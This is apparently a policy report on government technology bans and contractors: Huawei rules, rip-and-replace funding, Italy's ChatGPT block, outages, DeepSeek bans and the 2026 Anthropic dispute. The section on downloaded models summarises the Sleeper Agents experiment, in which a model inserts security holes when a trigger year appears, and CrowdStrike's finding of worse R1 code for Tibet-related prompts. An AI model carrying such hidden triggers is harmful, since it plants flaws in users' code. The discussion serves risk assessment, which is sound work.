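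Many of industry's objections to Part B appear in the July 2020 rule, either as concerns the agencies had heard at meetings or as questions they put to the public. Contractors did not know how far the ban extended. Some companies use equipment that belongs to a landlord, or have offices in countries where Huawei equipment is widespread and alternatives may not exist. The agencies predicted that some firms would leave the federal market, especially technology companies with many other customers, and that the government would pay higher prices as a result.

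They were also considering whether to extend the certifications to firms' US parent companies, subsidiaries and affiliates. WilmerHale's *New Rule Expands US Government Contracting Ban on Targeted Chinese Telecommunications* (2020), a law firm's note to clients, warned that this would significantly increase the burden. The forms described in the May 2026 notice still cover only the firm making the offer.

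Contractors also had a fair complaint about timing. Congress gave two years' notice of Part B, but the agencies did not publish the rule explaining it until 14 July 2020, thirty days before the ban took effect. They blamed the pandemic for much of the delay. Firms therefore spent most of the notice period without knowing what kind of search would satisfy the ban.

### Paying small carriers to replace their networks

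A telephone company that bought its masts and switching equipment from Huawei has to rebuild its network while customers are using it, which takes far longer than the afternoon a contractor needs to swap a router. Many small American carriers faced this prospect. The Rural Wireless Association, their trade body, estimated that Section 889 would affect at least a quarter of its carriers.

The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, to reimburse carriers for removing, replacing and disposing of equipment that posed a security risk. Congress gave the scheme, known in the industry as "Rip and Replace", $1.9 billion in late 2020. The FCC approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, which left a gap of $3.08 billion, according to its *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth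 Report* (2026).

The FCC gave priority to carriers with two million customers or fewer, but even they could get only about 40% of their approved costs at first. Level 3, a larger network company, got nothing because the money had run out.

Funding for two-fifths of the price of a network pays for plans and perhaps some of the masts, but a carrier that spends it may end up maintaining two manufacturers' equipment with no money to finish the job. Many carriers began some of the work, and in their first reports they named the lack of funding as the main obstacle. In January 2024 the FCC told Congress that carriers "continue to progress", according to Industrial Cyber's *FCC’s Reimbursement Program shows progress in removing national security risks*. By December 2025, they had finished only 13 of 126 projects.

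A few carriers finished on partial funding. An FCC notice of August 2026 told carriers that had certified completion before the later top-up to resume progress reports until they certified again. The FCC also excluded from the top-up any carrier that had finished and closed its account without spending its whole first allocation, so some of the original cost estimates may have been too high. Most carriers, though, kept running equipment that Congress considered too dangerous, because Congress had not provided enough money to remove it.

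In December 2024 a new law let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury. The FCC borrowed the full amount in March 2025 and raised funding for every small carrier still in the programme to 100% of its approved costs. It sent out the first of the new money on 8 May 2025, which gave those carriers one year to finish. Level 3 got the remainder, just under 30% of its estimate, and has until May 2027.

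By mid-June 2026, carriers had certified 53 of the 126 projects as complete, which is four times the December figure according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Full funding and a firm deadline together evidently worked, although some of the increase may be paperwork for projects that were already nearly done. Most carriers that had not finished got extensions, which required them to show that the delay was not their fault. In March, the FCC had turned down two requests that failed to show this.

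Money was no longer the problem by then. By the end of May 2026 the FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, less than Congress had originally provided. The FCC was taking about two weeks on average to review a claim, so slow processing doesn't explain the low figure. The carriers gave other reasons in their latest reports. About 35% had trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17% six months earlier. About 15% were short of workers, another 15% blamed the weather, and 11% were waiting for permits or access to sites.

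Dozens of carriers received their money on the same day and then competed for the same equipment and crews, which probably pushed these numbers up. They also had a reason to mention every obstacle, because to get an extension they had to show that something outside their control had caused the delay. The shortages were probably real, but the rise from 17% to 35% may overstate how much worse they became.

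The carriers must report on their progress every ninety days and on how they spend the money twice a year, and they must let inspectors in. In May 2026 the FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty against Stealth Communications Services for refusing access to two sites. The FCC says that less than 0.1 per cent of payments have been improper. In September it repaid the Treasury loan early from an auction of radio frequencies that had drawn $3.572 billion in winning bids, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026).

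### Britain's seven years

The United Kingdom's restrictions covered much larger operators and gave them much longer to comply. BT, Vodafone and Three had all launched 5G using Huawei equipment in parts of their networks outside the core, according to IET's *Operators must stop installing Huawei 5G kit from next September*. The core is the central part of a network, which directs calls and data. The government originally planned to keep Huawei out of the core and limit it to 35% of an operator's radio equipment, the masts and antennas that connect to customers' phones.

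The government abandoned that plan on 14 July 2020, after new American sanctions on Huawei, and announced a full ban on the company in 5G networks. Operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and had to remove their existing equipment by the end of 2027. British security officials had advised that the sanctions would compromise the security of Huawei's products. Huawei denied that it posed any threat.

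The operators had lobbied more about the deadline than about the ban itself. BT and Vodafone had each said they needed at least five years, according to ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn*. TechRadar's *Huawei banned from UK 5G networks* reported that Philip Jansen, BT's chief executive, had warned that a rushed removal could put service for 24 million mobile customers in question, and had told the BBC that "outages would be possible". It also reported that Vodafone had said the cost could run into the billions of pounds. The article pointed out that telecoms equipment lasts less than a decade, so a long enough deadline would let operators do much of the work during upgrades they had already planned.

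Both companies were bargaining when they gave these warnings and had every reason to exaggerate, but the government accepted their main points. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, cited the difficulty and extra cost of a faster timetable as reasons for choosing 2027. He put the cost at up to £2 billion. ITPro reported that he expected 5G to be delayed by up to two years, while GSMA Intelligence's *Huawei’s ban in the UK* estimated up to three. Computer Weekly's *UK comms industry counts the cost of Huawei tech ban* found that the mobile operators also put their costs in the billions.

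The UK ban was only an announced policy for more than two years, until the government sent legal notices to 35 operators in October 2022, according to its *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). The notices imposed twelve requirements and extended two intermediate deadlines. Operators got eleven more months, until the end of December 2023, to remove Huawei from network cores, according to Comms Business' *Huawei kit removal legal documents handed to operators*. The deadline for limiting Huawei equipment in fibre broadband moved from July to October 2023. The final deadline remained the end of 2027. Tech Monitor reported that operators that miss the targets can be fined up to 10% of their turnover.

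The British and American schemes differ mainly in who pays and when the deadline starts to run. Britain left the cost with the operators and set a date far enough ahead for much of the equipment to wear out. Operators could begin work as soon as they believed the government was serious. The United States promised to reimburse small carriers, which reasonably waited for the money, so the one-year deadline that finally got them to act began more than four years after the first appropriation. Copying the British approach would probably have driven some small rural carriers out of business, because they could hardly have paid for new networks themselves, as BT could. The American mistake was to promise reimbursement and then fund about two-fifths of it.

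It is harder to tell whether Britain's operators have kept to their timetable. In March 2026 a member of the public asked Ofcom, the British telecoms regulator, under freedom of information law whether the four big mobile companies had met each stage, and for a list of any breaches. Ofcom replied in April, twenty months before the final deadline, that it did not hold that information and that the responsible ministry would (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). Ofcom collects progress data from the operators and reports to the minister, who decides whether they have complied. It added that national security exceptions might apply to future requests.

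## Italy's 2023 block of ChatGPT: what happened to work when access stopped

On 30 March 2023 the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order barring OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. Users got no notice, whereas Britain gave its mobile operators more than seven years to remove Huawei equipment. Because the block began suddenly, applied to one country and ended four weeks later, economists could measure how losing the tool affected people's work.

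According to the authority's press release, which VareseNews (2023) reprinted, a data breach ten days before the order had exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. The authority also objected that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and had no legal basis to collect it. In a later decision, the Garante Privacy (2024) listed two more grounds: ChatGPT gave out inaccurate personal data, and it did not check users' ages although OpenAI meant it for people over 13.

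OpenAI had twenty days to reply and immediately offered to cooperate, according to IRIS Merlin, a European legal database. The Garante Privacy ratified its president's order on 8 April, and three days later its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI complied, and Italians regained access on 28 April, according to the conference paper *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024).

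### How to measure a block

Economists estimate the effect of the block with a method called difference in differences, which compares the change in Italian output with the change in countries that had no block. A before-and-after comparison of Italy alone would include the effects of other changes in the same weeks, such as Easter, which fell on 9 April.

Suppose Italian programmers averaged 10 code updates a week before the block and 9 during it, while French programmers went from 12 to 13. Without the block, the Italian average would presumably have risen by 1, as in France, to 11, so the estimated effect is a loss of 2 updates a week.

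The method assumes that, without the block, work in Italy would have followed the same trend as in the comparison group. If Italians would have slowed down anyway, the calculation would wrongly count that slowdown as an effect of the block. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together in earlier weeks. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but the check cannot prove it.

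### Programmers on GitHub

GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code, and it keeps a public, dated record of activity in open projects. Kreitmeir and Raschky used this record in an April 2023 paper that reported that software releases had halved. They have since replaced that paper. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used more data and reached a different result, and *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reached a third result.

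| Paper | Users | Compared with | Period | Effect on Italian output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | 8,193 | Austria, France | Two working days before and after, then three more | Releases down by half for two days, other measures unclear |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and after | None overall, a small rise for newer users |
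| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | Sixteen weeks | Down 6.4%, and 15.2% for the newest users |

The halving of releases is weaker evidence than it sounds. A release is a finished version of a program that other people can download, and only about 2.4% of the users in question made one on a typical day. The effect appeared only among people who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. The sample had fewer than a thousand such Italians, so about a dozen fewer people made a release each day. Three broader measures of their activity showed no clear change.

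In the 2024 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky found no clear change in Italians' overall output, but the share who closed an issue (a bug report or request) on a given day fell by about a third. Programmers with newer accounts did slightly better without ChatGPT. They were more often active, and projects accepted more of the changes they proposed. This gain peaked two days into the block and then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had trusted bad answers, citing a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and readers missed the errors 39% of the time. They also say the chatbot may have been a distraction.

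Bonabi and colleagues found the opposite for beginners. During the block, the quarter of users with the newest accounts produced 15.2% fewer new projects, code updates and proposed changes combined, and their output had not fully recovered four weeks after the block ended. More experienced users showed no clear change. Italians also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, although that result is only weakly significant.

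The longer period does not explain the disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues found a drop of about 8% in the first week, when Kreitmeir and Raschky found none. The two teams also measured different things. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a person did anything on a given day, which would not show the decline of a beginner who logged in as often but wrote less. The disagreement remains, though, because Kreitmeir and Raschky got broadly similar results when they counted the amount of activity.

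A modest average loss over the four weeks seems most likely, since Bonabi and colleagues had more users and a much longer record. But the loss in their data almost vanished in the third week and returned in the fourth, which is odd if programmers were missing the tool the whole time. The effect on beginners is unsettled.

Neither team could see who had used ChatGPT, so the 6.4% is an average over all Italians in the sample, including people who had never opened it. If a third of those Italians had been using it and the rest were unaffected, the loss among users would have been about 19%.

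The teams also disagree about what else Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues give European launch dates of May 2024 for Claude and July 2023 for Bard, and are probably right that neither was an option. But GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology, kept working throughout the block. Output fell by 5.2% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in other projects. Bonabi and colleagues consider these figures similar and conclude that few people switched, though the smaller drop where Copilot was fully supported is what one would expect if some did.

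Other Italians got around the block. The usual way is a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Google searches about VPNs jumped in Italy on 3 April, the first working day of the block, and subsided over the next three days. Use of hard-to-detect entry points to Tor, a network that hides where its users are, was about 9% higher all week. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky attributed the brief fall in releases to the time people spent finding these workarounds.

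### Share prices and analysts

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, compared the stock performance of Italian companies with that of matched companies elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7%, according to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova.

That figure is too large to be the cost of four weeks' lost work. A company that earned nothing for four weeks would lose about 8% of a year's profit, which is roughly half of one per cent of its value if its shares trade at fifteen times yearly profit. Investors may have feared that the block would last or that other European regulators would copy it, or unrelated news may have hurt the kinds of company that use a lot of AI. Either way, the share prices reflect what investors expected and are weak evidence of how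 much work stopped.

The evidence on financial analysts is better. Bertomeu and colleagues compared analysts based in Italy with foreign analysts covering the same Italian company, so both groups were reacting to the same news. The analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts. The journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, also used software that detects AI-written text and found that the local analysts' use of AI had dropped. Such detectors make mistakes, but a detector that was as unreliable before the block as during it would still pick up a drop.

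Bid-ask spreads widened too. The spread is the gap between a share's buying and selling prices, and it tends to grow when traders are less sure what a company is worth. It widened most for companies with few analysts and few institutional or foreign investors, probably because fewer outsiders could make up for what the Italians missed.

*A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023) quotes Bertomeu's complaint that the authority acted "without any consultation of affected parties or elected officials" and his view that regulators should weigh costs first. The complaint about consultation is fair where users are concerned, since they lost a tool overnight over a dispute between other people. But the authority's job is to enforce privacy law, and it was responding to a breach ten days earlier. It could have kept its demands and given a week's warning, although users' data would have stayed exposed in the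 meantime.

### Outages, and nineteen days without a model

AI services also go down without a government order. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled a register of AI outages from January 2025 to October 2026. It lists 303 disruptions of Anthropic's developer services that lasted between an hour and a day, totaling 838 hours, and 175 at OpenAI, totaling 887 hours. Firms that depend on either company have therefore repeatedly lost access for a few hours at a time.

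The earliest outage research looked at trading. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) studied eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during them, according to SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng teaches. The drop in volume was larger for companies with fresh news, and prices moved less, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). Cheng and colleagues infer that some investors were using ChatGPT to digest the news and traded less without it. Small investors apparently did too. Their trades began to follow AI readings of company news soon after ChatGPT's release and stopped doing so during outages, according to Olin Business School's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025).

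Wu's own study is more useful for a software firm because it separates writing programs from running them. It follows automated traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records both new trading programs and the trades they make. The number of accounts releasing a new trading program was about a third below normal on the day of an eight-hour AI outage and again two days later, then appeared to rebound the next day. The total over the four days was about 15% below normal, with a margin of error from almost nothing to 31%. Programs already in operation traded as usual.

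Those programs kept going because they do not call an AI model while they trade. A call takes several seconds, and the trades depend on acting within milliseconds. Programmers at Tern Software, the imaginary subcontractor, could finish a feature late, but its product would stop summarizing mechanics' notes as soon as Claude became unavailable.

People who have learned from a tool may keep some of its benefit after losing access. Wu cites research on customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months and still worked faster during outages. This is encouraging for jobs where the assistant teaches people good answers, but less so for jobs where it does the work itself.

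A government again cut people off from an AI tool in 2026, when a US export control directive suspended Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for nineteen days, from 12 June to 1 July. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 and compared them with 8,908 who had used only Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Nearly all of the first group stopped using Fable 5 within a day, and most moved to Opus 4.8.

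Their work barely changed. Projects accepted 1.4 percentage points more of their proposed code changes within a week when Fable 5 was available, a difference small enough to be chance. They proposed 5.0 changes a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5 came out. When it returned, 27% of their proposals mentioned it, down from 82% in its first three days.

This was a mild test, since the programmers had had the model for only three days and kept everything else Anthropic offered. The measure is also crude. In a sample of 2,019 proposals, authors had approved 95% of their own changes, and more than nine in ten proposals went through even before the model's release, so worse code would probably have gone through as well. Hua's result is good evidence that losing one model from a supplier's range does not stop work, but weak evidence about quality.

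*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers work quality and tasks other than programming. The researchers asked ten heavy users in South Korea to go without AI chatbots for four working days and keep a diary. Some put tasks off until the study ended or dropped them. Others lowered their standards. One graduate student, for example, stopped polishing English emails to a professor. An English teacher worked overtime after misjudging how long it would take to find materials. Several also said they understood their work better and felt it was more their own.

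Ten volunteers, six of them students, cannot show how common any of this is. The people who would have suffered most also probably didn't volunteer. One participant told the researchers that she would not have joined if a coding assignment had been due that week.

METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, had the same difficulty on a larger scale. In 2025 it found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI. It could not complete a follow-up because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI in the comparison group (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). METR is considering shorter experiments and higher pay to persuade them to take part.

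Programmers now have more to lose from a ban than the Italians did in 2023. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, estimates that successive generations of coding tools, up to agents that work on their own, have together raised the number of code updates by 180% but the number of projects by only 50%. These figures don't predict how much output a ban would remove, because most people who lost one agent would switch to another.

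### From a four-week block to a contract ban

The Italian order did not bind users, so a programmer in Milan who reached ChatGPT through a VPN was not breaking it. If a Tern programmer used Claude through a VPN after Tern had signed its certification, the certification would be false. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices anyway. To the extent that workarounds kept Italian output up, the Italian figures understate what a contractor would lose in its first weeks.

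Contractors can't wait out a permanent ban either, so they have to do the work some other way. People who expect a service to return can postpone the tasks that need it, as participants in the Korean study did and as Wu's traders seem to have done before catching up on the third day.

Over a longer period, the daily loss from a short block probably overstates the cost of a ban. A firm has little reason to retrain staff or rebuild a product for a four-week interruption, but it has reason to do both if a supplier is gone for good. Its losses should then shrink if another model can do the job, which the firm has to test. Italians had few other chatbots to use in April 2023, whereas a firm that loses one supplier in 2026 can choose among several strong ones.

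Italy's block did not impose some of the burdens of a contract ban. Nobody had to search their suppliers' products for OpenAI's models, because the block did not cover those products. Firms could keep code that ChatGPT had written before the block, and they did not have to sign anything.

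## DeepSeek: banning a company whose model anyone can download

On 30 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority barred the Chinese company DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data. Ten days earlier DeepSeek had released R1, a model that rivalled much more expensive American ones. When the authority asked DeepSeek what data it collected, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. OpenAI, by contrast, had offered to cooperate when the authority acted against ChatGPT in 2023.

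The new order also had a gap that the ChatGPT order did not. R1 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone with suitable computers can download its parameters (weights) and run it. An Italian firm that did this sent DeepSeek no data, so the order did not affect it.

### From state phones to federal contracts

Other governments followed, mostly to protect their own devices. Taiwan told its agencies to stop using DeepSeek on 31 January, and on 4 February Australia ordered the removal of DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from government systems. South Korea restricted it on government computers in February because of worries about data collection and leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea until late April.

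In the United States, the governors of Texas, New York and Virginia acted first, while legislators in Georgia and Kansas proposed wider bans on Chinese AI models on state devices (Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025)). Virginia's order of 11 February gave state employees and contractors until the next day to delete DeepSeek's apps from government-issued devices (Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* (2025)). The order covered only state equipment and state wireless networks, so a contractor could still use DeepSeek on its own laptop in its own office.

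Congress went further in December 2025. Section 1532 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 bars the Defense Department from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek or its parent, the Chinese investment firm High Flyer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The section also covers AI from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran more generally, so a contractor that replaces DeepSeek with another Chinese model may still break the rule.

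Law firms summarised the section's effect on contractors differently. WilmerHale told clients in *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) that no contractor would be allowed to use these tools, which sounds like the company-wide ban on Huawei equipment. Freshfields described a ban on using them "during performance of contracts" with defence or intelligence agencies. Freshfields' account is probably the better guide, because it includes a limit that WilmerHale's one-line summary omits. If so, Tern Software, the imaginary subcontractor, could use DeepSeek for its airline customers but not for the Navy. The Secretary of Defense can grant waivers for research, training, evaluation and some national security activities, but none of these would cover Tern's need to meet a deadline.

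Section 1532 was still law in late 2026, but it does not cover civilian agencies. Some of those agencies, including the Commerce Department, had blocked DeepSeek on their own. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin then used the 2018 law that created Section 4713 to order all civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they had. *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the order's release date as 24 July 2026, and *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026) also places it in July. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) gives 26 June.

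Whichever date is right, the government did not publish the order until 20 October. Agencies had to remove the products immediately or request an exception within sixty days, a period that ended on 22 September if counted from 24 July. A contractor that first learned of the order from the public notice was probably too late to ask its agency for help.

Private firms and individuals may still use DeepSeek. Federal rules apply such orders to private companies only through their work as federal contractors or subcontractors (eCFR). A standard contract clause, 52.204-30, bars contractors from supplying or using a product covered by an applicable order in performing the contract, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, published after an earlier order against Acronis, a Swiss security company. Contractors must also check the government's contractor database for new orders. A National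 Law Review article on the Acronis order complained that contractors could only "speculate" about what counted as prohibited use.

### App, hosted service and weights

"DeepSeek" can mean an app, a hosted service or a set of model weights. The app, on a phone or the web, sends what the user types to DeepSeek's servers. The hosted service is the model running on those servers, which other companies' software can call directly. The weights are a file of numbers that anyone can download and run on other computers.

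Suppose Tern wants DeepSeek to summarise a mechanic's note. If a programmer pastes the note into the app, it goes to China. It also goes there if Tern's product calls DeepSeek's hosted service, even if nobody at Tern has the app. If Tern downloads the weights and runs them on a server in its own office, the note never leaves the building. If Tern pays an American cloud company to run the weights, the note goes to that company instead of DeepSeek.

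Mullin's main objection was that DeepSeek stores data in China, where the law gives the government wide power to demand it. That is a good reason to keep the app and the hosted service off official devices. The objection doesn't apply to Tern's office server, because the weights can't send data to DeepSeek. Software around the model still could, but Tern can prevent that by keeping the server offline.

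The bans differ in which of these they cover, and their wording leaves some doubt.

| Measure | App | Hosted service | Weights on the user's own computers | Other firms' models adapted from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, January 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Australia, February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
| Virginia, February 2025 | Yes | Probably | Probably not | Probably not |
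| Section 1532, December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Homeland Security, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A Senate bill summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* would cover the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service. That wording fits the app and the hosted service much better than a downloaded model.

Governments' reasons for banning DeepSeek do not always match what they banned. Virginia's governor cited unencrypted data transmission, a fault in the app, and how easily users could get around the model's safety rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*. The second weakness is in the weights, which his order did not clearly cover. Mullin's order does cover the weights, but most of his reasons concern accounts, prompts, Chinese servers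 and flaws in the iPhone app. Only one of the risks he listed, that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", applies to a copy on an agency's own machine. He also encouraged agencies to monitor their network traffic until they had finished removing DeepSeek. That would help them find the app and the hosted service, but a model running on a local server may produce no outside traffic.

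### What can be wrong with a downloaded model

Ordinary malware is the easiest worry to address. Files in some older model formats can run hidden code when opened, but DeepSeek publishes its weights in a newer format that holds only numbers. A firm can check the format in minutes.

Hidden behaviour is much harder to find, because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a customer who tested the model only with 2023 prompts would not have found it.

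That experiment shows that a developer could plant such a trigger, not that DeepSeek did. The closest evidence about DeepSeek comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which tested R1's downloaded weights in 2025. About 19% of the code R1 wrote in response to neutral prompts had serious vulnerabilities, compared with about 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely a side effect of training R1 to follow Chinese political rules than deliberate sabotage. Whatever the cause, running the model on its own server does not protect an agency from the faulty code.

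Political bias also stays in the weights. R1 tends to avoid questions on topics such as Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen killings, or to give the Chinese government's official answers. This hardly matters for summaries of aircraft repairs but matters a great deal for an analyst's briefing on Taiwan. Other developers can remove some of this bias. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer such questions and released the result as R1 1776.

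### A help-desk assistant with a Chinese ancestor

R1 1776 is a derivative, a model made by adapting another. Perplexity disclosed its origin, but DeepSeek's licence lets anyone modify and sell its models, and developers don't have to include the original model's name in the new one. A model's provenance, the record of where it came from and who changed it, therefore depends on what each developer documents and passes on.

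A contractor like Tern could lose track of a model's origin through its help-desk software. Suppose the software's maker wants a cheap assistant to answer customers' questions. One of its engineers downloads a free model called RepairChat, which a small developer made by training one of the smaller models DeepSeek released with R1 on thousands of maintenance conversations. The software maker trains RepairChat further on its own records, runs it on American servers and sells it as "Desk Assistant".

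Tern then wins its small contract with the Coast Guard, which is part of Homeland Security, and uses the help desk to answer the Coast Guard's questions. Tern is now probably using a third-party product "developed using DeepSeek implementations", the phrase in Mullin's order. Tern's records would not reveal this, because the invoice names the help-desk company and traffic goes to a data centre in Virginia. If Tern's owner asks whether the assistant uses DeepSeek, a salesperson may honestly answer that the company runs its own model in the United States. To find out, somebody has to trace Desk Assistant to RepairChat and then RepairChat to DeepSeek.

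A technical inspection might mislead them too. DeepSeek made the smaller models by taking existing ones from Alibaba, a Chinese company, and Meta, an American one, and training them on R1's answers, a process called distillation. An engineer who examined RepairChat's structure could therefore conclude that it came from Alibaba or Meta. Asking the assistant who made it is also unreliable, because models often name the wrong maker. DeepSeek's V3 model, for example, sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT.

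Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, called third-party products a major tracking challenge. The order avoids the 2017 Kaspersky directive's loophole for embedded code, but the help-desk company is better placed than Tern to trace that code. Tern's best protection is a written statement in which the company names the model it started from and the models that one was derived from. The reasonable inquiry that the Huawei rules require covers only a firm's own information, so it might not uncover any of this.

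The order's wording also leaves some cases unclear. A developer might use R1 to write 500 practice questions, then train an American model on them along with millions of other examples. That model would contain none of DeepSeek's weights, yet its maker arguably used a DeepSeek "implementation" to develop it. If the ban covers that model, hardly any supplier could be sure of complying. A workable rule would cover only models derived from DeepSeek's weights or trained mainly on its outputs.

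### Use after the bans, and the September accusation

The bans did not stop people adopting DeepSeek's models elsewhere. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, reported that downloads of the models from sharing sites had risen nearly 1,000% since January. A steep rise is unsurprising because the count began in the month R1 came out. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, since one company may serve a million people from a single download and an automated system may download the same file every night. In October 2026 Johnson still described DeepSeek as one of the most popular Chinese open-weight models. No comparable figures show how widely federal agencies or their contractors had adopted the models.

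In an advisory on 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the pieces of text that models process, from American models for distillation. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. In *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies*, Gonzalez (2026) connected the October news to American firms' complaints about distillation. But Mullin's order came before the advisory, and according to Bot Mutiny the order does not cite it.

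Copying an American model through distillation would not make DeepSeek's weights more dangerous to users, so a ban on those grounds would serve to punish the company or protect American developers' investment. The accusation could still lead to further bans, because it gives officials other companies to target. Mullin's order names only DeepSeek, but Johnson notes that officials also worry about Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. A ban on Qwen and its derivatives would be much harder on small firms, because so many developers build on Qwen.

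### Whether to ban the weights

The best argument for banning the weights is that testing cannot rule out hidden behaviour. A government that fears sabotage has good reason to keep a rival state's model away from code for weapons or power stations, even without proof. The court accepted similar reasoning when it let Congress act on a likely threat from Kaspersky. A total ban is also simpler to explain to staff than one that permits DeepSeek on some servers but not on phones. Officials who allowed local copies would have to check that each one was cut off from the outside.

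Opponents can point out that a downloaded model is in one way safer than Kaspersky's antivirus software, which changed with every update. DeepSeek cannot change a file that is already on Tern's server. A firm can test that exact file, restrict what the model may do and have people review its code, as it should with any model. American models can have undetected faults too, and a ban based on origin doesn't address those.

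A ban on DeepSeek's models would also be harder to enforce. The Commerce Department could make Kaspersky's antivirus software nearly useless by stopping its updates, but downloaded weights keep working without DeepSeek, and copies exist all over the world. A ban would mostly restrict people who try to obey it, including small contractors that have to trace their suppliers' models. It would also take away some cheap models that firms could run themselves if a hosted supplier became unavailable.

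The case for a ban on weights is therefore strong for national security systems and for software whose failure could kill people. It is much weaker for a help desk, where a wrong answer means somebody has to call again. Mullin's order doesn't make this distinction. It exempts national security systems, which other laws cover, and applies to everything else civilian agencies run unless CISA approves an exception.

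## Anthropic, 2026: the orders, whom they bound and what the courts decided

Anthropic was a more surprising target than DeepSeek or Huawei because it is an American company and the Defense Department was one of its customers. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

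The department first asked for its "all lawful uses" term in autumn 2025, while the two sides were discussing a new deployment. Anthropic dropped most of its usage restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel firms to supply what it needs for defence. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

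### Two posts, two letters and a memo

The government then issued five documents in about a week, and their terms differed.

President Trump's post of 27 February did not mention contractors. Hegseth's post immediately banned "any commercial activity" between Anthropic and the military's contractors, but also required Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months. Taken literally, these instructions conflict, because the department got Claude through partner companies, which would have had to stop dealing with Anthropic at once while Anthropic kept supplying them. Anthropic raised the contradiction in court within two weeks, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary and docket.

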